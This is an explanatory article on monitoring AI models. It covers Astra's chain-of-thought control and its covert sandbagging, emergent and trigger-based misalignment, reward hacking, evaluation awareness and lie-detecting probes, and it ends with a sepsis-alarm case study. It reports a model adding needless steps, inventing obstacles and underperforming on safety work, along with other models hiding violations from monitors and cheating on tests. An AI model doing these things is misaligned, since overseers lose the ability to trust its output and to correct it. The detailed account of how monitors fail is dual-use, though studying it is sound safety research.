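A badly chosen reward may also make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models with rewards that favoured something other than the stated task, much as the thumbs-up ratings favoured flattery in GPT-4o. The best g-mean² for any model and task was 0.34, not far above what a coin toss would score, and most errors were misses. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised two versions of the measure by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, because the evidence was missing from the text.

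### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, it announced that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Part of the decline appeared without any instruction to hide something. On Guan's evaluations, Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths when the monitor saw only the chain of thought, and generally lower when it saw everything. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when both models wrote more.

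The gap did not close everywhere. In one test, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of the opinion. This closely resembles the thyroid results in a much larger model. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. Astra also scored higher than Sol overall when the monitor saw only actions and answers. OpenAI doesn't treat all of this as progress, since Astra scored higher in one test only because it hid a violation less skilfully.

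Other tests measured what Astra can do without visible reasoning, or when someone tells it how to reason. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, carried out some of them:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon for competition maths without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeys instructions about the form of its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
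| The same, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| A monitor of the reasoning detects deliberate underperformance that the model was told to conceal (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The time horizon, the problem length at which the model fails half the time, matters most for the argument about necessity. It has grown more than eightfold, though AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. If the increase is even roughly right, many tasks that once required written reasoning no longer do. These tasks are now at Level 0, where neither Emmons nor Bürger would expect the chain of thought to be reliable.

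The results on control also overturned a reassurance from March 2026, when OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when they knew about a monitor, and that their limited ability to do so was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. Six months later, OpenAI's new model could control its chain of thought much better than those earlier models.

A monitor can still catch misbehavior if the model's actions reveal it. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems, a specialized monitor with access to everything caught almost every case. OpenAI's production system, which has to decide when to page the security team, sometimes gave such cases too low a priority. Deliberate underperformance, where reading the reasoning was supposed to help most, was far harder to detect because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model failed or held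 back. On questions about dangerous knowledge, the first layer of the production monitor caught almost none of it from either model. OpenAI concluded that if a model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. The first point is a fair caveat for the results on evasion, but it does not explain the lower scores on Guan's evaluations, which gave the model no such instruction.

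The cause of the increase in control, which accompanied the model's growing ability to work without written reasoning, is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the chain of thought to any significant extent during training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase.

Astra's architecture attracted attention because it reportedly uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times and so allow more computation per written token. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

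OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline beyond a limit it did not name unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the OpenAI summary that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### A failure that the reasoning did not reveal

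Astra later underperformed on real work without being asked to. OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety research it added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. In most of these sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour, according to the OpenAI report that thezvi reproduces in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

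The researchers confirmed the problem with a comparison much like Bürger's. They gave Astra matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as work on a model's capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown this pattern.

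Running such pairs before the release could have revealed the gap without anyone reading Astra's reasoning. But someone would have had to suspect that the word "safety" mattered. The thyroid experiments could vary each of the 22 facts in a patient's record in turn, whereas an ordinary request has no such list of factors.

The comparison also does not show why the model underperformed. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes on the findings, sees no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds these tasks dubious and does not want to refuse them openly.

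## Misaligned tendencies that standard tests do not show

Astra did worse work when a task's description mentioned safety research, and a test without such descriptions would have missed the problem. More generally, a model can pick up a harmful tendency in training, pass the usual tests for it and show it only in certain contexts. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

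*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which some of the same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks where the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

The effect also occurs without code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of wrong advice from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. They did this for eight fields, and the model became broadly misaligned each time. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice,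 and it is also harder to spot in a training file. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect.

Reward models can become misaligned in the same way. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), two misaligned reward models preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of test pairs. Their overall scores fell by less than 5.5 points and stayed above that of an unmodified reward model from another family, so a developer choosing among the three by overall score would have picked a misaligned one.

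### A feature that rises before the behaviour

Wang and colleagues looked for the change inside the model. A layer's activations for one token are a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

- x is the list of activations for one token.
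- d₁ to dₙ are fixed directions that the autoencoder has learned. Each one is a feature, and ideally it corresponds to a recognizable concept.
- f₁ to fₙ are the strengths of the features. For any one token, nearly all of them are zero.
- b is a constant.

The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. The team narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts likely to elicit bad behaviour, and calculated how much the average strength of each feature had changed.
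2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
3. They steered the model with each of these, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs: x′ = x + λdₖ. They looked for features that made the original model misaligned when λ was positive and the fine-tuned models better behaved when it was negative. Ten features stood out.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

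The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its first training texts. Strengthening a villainous character is then an easy way to lower the loss during fine-tuning, because it makes all the bad answers in the data more probable at once, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

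Two independent studies offer some support for this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

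The toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, always with 6,000 examples in total, and compared the feature with the results of their behavioural test:

| Training data | Bad examples at which the feature had clearly risen | Bad examples at which the test showed misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 5% (300 examples) | 25% (1,500 examples) |
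| Code | 5% (300 examples) | 75% (4,500 examples) |

The model trained on 5% bad examples passed the test, so these figures alone cannot show whether the alarm was early or false. Another experiment by the team suggests that the feature can detect real problems that the test misses. They trained a model to cheat on programming problems, and it scored 0% on the same misalignment test. But the toxic persona feature had become more active, and further tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

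The team acknowledges that this was an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that reliably produced it, and selected the feature from models that had it. A developer who had never seen the failure would not know which of 2.1 million features to watch. The team therefore also ranked the features by their change on the fine-tuning data, without using the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, few enough for a person to examine. But the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so these features probably stood out more than they would after a full training process that changes many things at once.

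### Misalignment behind a trigger

Real training data rarely consists entirely of bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. They repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string, as in a programming task.

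| Share of insecure code in training | Prompt | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mixture up to 90% | Standard | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Python format | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Python format | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The bad answers are as broad as before and unrelated to code, but they appear only when the prompt resembles the bad training examples.

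Some misalignment appeared in Python format even with 5% insecure code. At that share, Wang's feature had risen but Wang's test still showed no misalignment, so the feature may have detected a tendency of this kind. The link is plausible but unproven, because Wang's team mixed the insecure code with secure code instead of conversations.

The trigger can be much less technical. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, did not change.

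Repairing a model can create the same false impression. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment their test could measure. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 good conversations and also got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python format, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. That is still low, but programmers often ask for answers in code format.

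Testing with the right trigger is easy for someone who knows what was wrong with the training data. Other testers would have to guess a trigger such as fish, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could search through all the possible triggers.

### Reward hacking and agentic tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar gap in more realistic training. They gave a model information about reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before the tests can run. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own production training where such tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research.

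The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but on some agentic tests it remained at up to 70% of its earlier rate. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 20% of agentic tasks would still misbehave in up to 14% of them.

The safety training used the same kind of prompt as the chat-like tests, so the good result on those tests was weak evidence about the model's behavior on other tasks. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had a similar weakness. Agentic tests were available to address the blind spot, so it was not an inherent limit of testing.

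In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the first part of the result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases, so cheating was usually the only way to pass. Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to cheat.

They also tried to prevent the problem by training the model, before the reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful and acceptable. They hoped that a model with this belief would not come to see itself as bad when it cheated. The documents had worked by every test of belief, as the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. After the reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents, so its professed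 beliefs were a poor guide to how later training would change it. The average misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in the runs with the documents and between 0.25 and 0.36 in those without.

A simpler method, inoculation prompting, did work in this experiment. It adds a line to the training prompt saying that cheating is acceptable in this case. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it when training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues warn that the added line can become a trigger for misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 with such a line to give false answers to trivia questions, and repeating the line later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had generated its own training examples, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works.

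### When a model takes the situation for a test

The triggers discussed so far came from the training data. A test can also act as a trigger if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it could distort any behavioural test, including agentic ones. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

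A model may write in its reasoning that it is probably being tested, but it need not. Anthropic therefore also looks at activations. In its audits, an investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The share of transcripts at or above this level has been rising, as cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

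| Model | Transcripts with a score of 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2. If the model noticed a test and behaved better, the audit was too favourable, but the same 43% could include cases where it behaved worse or much the same.

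To check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers can suppress that awareness and repeat the test. They collect prompts that look like tests and similar prompts that look like real use, then average the model's activations for each group. Subtracting the real-use average from the test average gives a direction v that roughly represents "this is a test". During the repeated test, they subtract a multiple of v from the model's activations, x′ = x − λv, and compare the rates of bad behaviour in the two runs.

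Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse rose modestly, and most other results hardly changed. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a slightly larger effect, which it again called modest, on deception and on the omission of important facts.

Such small effects make it hard to draw a firm conclusion. Anthropic points out that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, which would help it in real use too. The suppression may also have been incomplete, since it reduced Opus 4.6's written comments about being tested more than its unwritten awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a marker when it takes a situation for a test. A line in the system prompt saying that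 this was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and subtracting a direction worked less well.

The direction may also represent more than test recognition. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering an open model with sycophancy-related features raised its measured evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related features. A high reading could therefore come from sycophancy. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that the strength of the internal representation did not reliably predict whether a model mentioned the test or how much its answers changed.

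In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six models respected warnings they came across during long tasks, and compared the results with similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave better when they notice a test.

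The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warnings for an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen varied the prompt, telling models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The test situations only approximately matched the real ones, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

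In a small experiment, a newer Claude model cheated less when told that its task was part of a benchmark. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With Fable 5.1, the same line changed the rate from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which had the highest score in Anthropic's audits. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the large drop comes from one task. The added line named what the benchmark measures, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a test's perceived purpose matters more than the fact of being tested.

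The bias can go in either direction, so developers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every test score. They need to measure the bias for each model and type of test, or find a measurement that depends less on the model's behavior.

### How to build a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether a certain property is present. It needs less interpretation than a dictionary of 2.1 million features, but its builder has to decide in advance what to look for. Building one takes four steps:

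1. Collect examples and label each one, for instance as "honest" or "lie".
2. Run the model on every example and save its activations h at a chosen layer and token.
3. Fit a classifier to the labelled activations. The simplest is a linear probe, which calculates p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c)). The fitting procedure adjusts the weights w and the constant c until p is close to 1 for lies and close to 0 for honest examples.
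4. Choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. If 1% of honest examples score above 0.9, a threshold of 0.9 gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

The largest recent attempt is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI. The team assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know to be false. Most are existing conversations to which the team added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Nearly every label follows from the conversation itself, so the same examples can be used with many models. The team also built larger probes that combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

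They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in half of the conditions, also an instruction to secretly do a harmful or unwanted side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

### Probes against monitors that read text

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. They measured both by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad step scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50% for guessing.

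| Set of agent tasks | Best probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| BashArena | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The small difference in AUROC is misleading, because AUROC takes every possible threshold into account, including ones with far too many false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than the text monitor Kimi K3 did. Probes also take far less compute to run, because they reuse numbers the model already computes.

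The comparison gave the probes one advantage. The text monitors could not see the agent's system prompt, which apparently contained the secret instruction, but the agent had read it, so its activations could reflect it. The probes did more than detect the instruction, since the steps before the agent began its side task counted as harmless. Still, a text monitor with access to the agent's reasoning might have performed as well as the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues left such monitors out because they expect written reasoning to become less informative.

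In earlier comparisons, probes matched or beat text monitors at predicting unsafe answers and at detecting some kinds of dishonesty, but internal methods did not help an automated agent that audits other models.

A false-positive rate of 1% is also too high for a monitor that reads every step. If the errors are independent, an honest agent that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Suppose one step in 10,000 is harmful and the probe catches 90% of those. In a million steps, it would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The real false-positive rate may be higher than 1%, because the team set each threshold on the same data they used to report the results.

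Operators can reduce the burden of monitoring by running a probe on everything and a more expensive monitor only on what the probe flags. OpenAI reportedly does this, running activation classifiers on every token its most closely watched models generate and escalating suspicious cases. Google's researchers have developed probes for production use with Gemini, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that probes often detect risky conversations earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers. But if the second monitor reads only text, it may dismiss the cases that only the activations reveal.

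Deployed probes also need checking whenever the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept a probe and its threshold fixed while the model received harmless updates. The false-positive rate shifted, but AUROC hardly changed. For example, if harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. An update that adds 0.5 to the scores of all prompts, harmful and harmless, does not change their ranking, so the AUROC stays the same, but the probe now flags 3.4% of harmless prompts.

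An engineer who tracked only AUROC would miss most of these failures. Counting the probe's false alarms on prompts known to be harmless caught most of the damaging updates. With 1,000 such prompts, the update in the example would raise the expected number of false alarms from 10 to 34.

### Is a probe any better than the proxies it replaces?

A probe is also a proxy, because it learns whatever separates the two groups of labelled examples, which may not be the property its builder wanted to detect. Lies are particularly hard to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, warn that researchers often test lie detectors on models trained to deny having a hidden goal, without establishing that the models believe they have it.

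This doubt applies to both the successes and the failures of probes. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on such models. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested probes on seven of the same models and one of their own. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 90% on five of the eight. The worst result was 63%, for a model trained to underperform secretly in maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model did not really believe it had the goal, since the probe reached 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but we can't tell from the 63% alone whether the label was wrong or the probe was bad.

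A probe's labels also cover only some dangerous behavior. A probe for lies is not designed to detect harmful intent, and a misleading statement that is literally true should not trigger it. The model that openly recommended robbing a bank probably would not trigger it either, because it was not hiding anything.

The best argument for probes comes from cases where the text cannot help. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which only one of them had. Because the denials were the same, a monitor that read only the text could do no better than guess. A probe that read the models' activations separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. The probe had learned from conversations in which the lie was visible in the text, so it had generalized to a new kind of lie.

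That does not always require a trained probe. The team also asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Across the eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for one of the large probes. On the agent tasks, it did worse than the best probes.

Monitors that read activations can also miss behaviour that appears only under a trigger. The team trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company's services and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%. It flagged only 2% of the same denials made to free users, no more than its false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, when talking to free users, in some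 sense does not believe it has the goal. An auditor who tested only the free version would have found nothing, even with the probe.

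## A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors' own suspicion

A monitor can look accurate because its inputs already show that someone else has detected the problem. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm installed in hundreds of US hospitals, had this weakness. Here the AI system is the monitor, and the failure it should detect is a patient's illness. The model separated patients with sepsis from other patients well over whole hospital stays, but it did no better than chance in the hours before doctors had ordered any test or treatment for sepsis.

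Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection that can stop organs from working properly. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early antibiotics and fluids lower the risk of death, but the first signs are easy to misread. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a notice from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), lists fever, a high heart rate and a low white blood cell count, all of which can point to other conditions.

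### How the alarm works

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using in 2021. It released the sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, like a linear probe, and calculates a score from 0 to 100 using a weighted sum of entries in the patient's record, including antibiotics. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, and each hospital sets the threshold for an alert.

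Epic developed the model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters, using a definition of sepsis that later caused problems. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as sepsis cases if their hospital had billed for sepsis, and Epic dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised probably didn't count as a case.

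### The Michigan validation of 2021

Epic's information sheet listed the model's AUROC as 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC measures how well the model's scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked this claim at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and 2,552 of the stays (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63 when they counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the alarm missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays (18%), and only 12% of these involved sepsis.

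The alarm caught 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, meaning before the onset or within three hours after it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* adds that 60% of the patients the alarm missed did get antibiotics in time. From these figures one can work out how the alarm did with each group:

| Patients with sepsis | Alarm | No alarm | Share with an alarm |
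|---|---|---|---|
| Received antibiotics in time | 660 | About 1,025 | 39% |
| Did not receive them in time | 183 | About 684 | 21% |

The alarm was therefore nearly twice as likely to flag patients whom doctors were treating promptly as to flag patients who needed the warning. It can't have caused this by speeding up treatment, because the study excluded hospital stays in which staff could have received an alert. But this doesn't prove that the model was copying the doctors, since obvious cases are easier for both to recognize.

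Epic objected that the study was hypothetical. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. It added that the alarm would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic also said the model had detected sepsis up to four hours before clinicians did, and that customers could see its full formula.

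The complaint about the threshold has limited force. Six was within Epic's recommended range of five to eight, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The 183 patients are a real benefit, though staff would have had to respond to alerts in 38 stays for each of them. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, told the University of Michigan that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. He did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation.

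### The same alarm at different cut-offs

Wong, Otles and colleagues had stopped the clock when a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Doctors often act sooner. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore looked for the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. They used four kinds of order as signs:

- a blood culture, which is a test for bacteria in the blood;
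- a measurement of lactate, a substance that can build up in sepsis;
- antibiotics;
- intravenous fluids.

At least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. The study covered 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, with sepsis in 3,766. For each stay, the team took the highest score before a cut-off and calculated the AUROC from these scores. They then moved the cut-off:

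| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | Not given | 6% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model and the hospital are the same in every row. A developer who tested the alarm on whole stays would have seen an excellent result, but much of it would have come from scores that appeared after a doctor had acted. News reports such as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* gave 53% as the final figure, which is the result for blood cultures alone. The strictest cut-off gives 0.47.

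This flaw in the testing was avoidable. Hospital records contain the time of each order, so Epic or any of its customers could have made the same comparison years earlier.

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, perhaps partly because the model had different amounts of time to score the two groups. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, and most had an order before that, so the model had little time to give them a high score. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours. Unless they also received one of the four orders, they had far longer to reach a high score by chance.

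Kamran and colleagues controlled for the shortage of early data with a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order. Epic's fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. The difference of 0.06 is a better measure than the full drop of how much Epic's model relied on what doctors had done. The study shows clearly that the alarm gave no useful early warning at this hospital, but it is less conclusive about the reason.

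### How a suspicion becomes a high score

The most likely reason is that a worried doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and the model uses the antibiotics as an input. Once they enter the record, the score rises at the next calculation, and test results may raise it further later. The alarm then goes off for a risk that the doctor has already begun to treat.

Training encouraged this, because Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the point when a clinician intervened. The records that best predict an intervention are those clinicians produce when they are about to intervene. In Tech Brew's *Study disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse reported* (2021), Singh describes the model as "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing". Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the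 model's inputs.

A hypothetical ward of eight patients shows how large the effect can be. An alarm gives each patient a few points for vital signs, which here are unrelated to sepsis, and adds 20 when a doctor orders antibiotics. It alerts the staff at a score of 10.

| Invented patient | Sepsis | Doctor orders antibiotics | Highest score before any order | Highest score over the whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
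| A | Yes | Yes | 2 | 22 |
| B | Yes | Yes | 4 | 24 |
| C | Yes | Yes | 8 | 28 |
| D | Yes | No | 5 | 5 |
| E | No | No | 1 | 1 |
| F | No | No | 3 | 3 |
| G | No | No | 7 | 7 |
| H | No | No | 9 | 9 |

Pairing each patient who has sepsis with each one who doesn't gives 16 pairs. Over the whole stay, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.88. The alarm catches three of the four sepsis cases with no false alarms. Before any order, the patient with sepsis scores higher in only 8 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.50. All three correct alerts come after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, and the alarm never fires for Patient D, whom nobody suspects of having sepsis.

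Removing the antibiotics from the inputs would show that this alarm does not detect sepsis. This check is harder with a real patient record, because laboratory tests carry medical information but the decision to order one also reveals a doctor's concern. Scoring the alarm only on the period before the first order avoids having to judge each input separately.

### Can a late alarm still help?

Some hospitals have reported benefits from the original model. Responding to Kamran's study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had found that patients had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

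The best evidence for a benefit comes from a randomized experiment at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Emergency patients received either standard care or care with an early warning system that alerted both physicians and pharmacists. Flagged patients received antibiotics significantly faster when staff could see the alert, and they had more days alive and out of hospital. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* attributes this kind of result to Epic's model.

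An alarm can have this effect without discovering anything. In Kamran's data, a lactate test was the first order in 47% of the sepsis cases, and a patient may wait some time between that test and the first dose of antibiotics. An alert during the wait can prompt a pharmacist to act sooner. Some lactate tests may also be routine, in which case counting only alerts before the first order is unfair to the alarm, because nobody suspects sepsis yet when the test is ordered. An alarm meant to find overlooked patients has to work before the first order, while one meant as a reminder can be useful until treatment starts.

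### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They repeated Kamran's check, moving the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture:

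| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before the first order | Median warning before the first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
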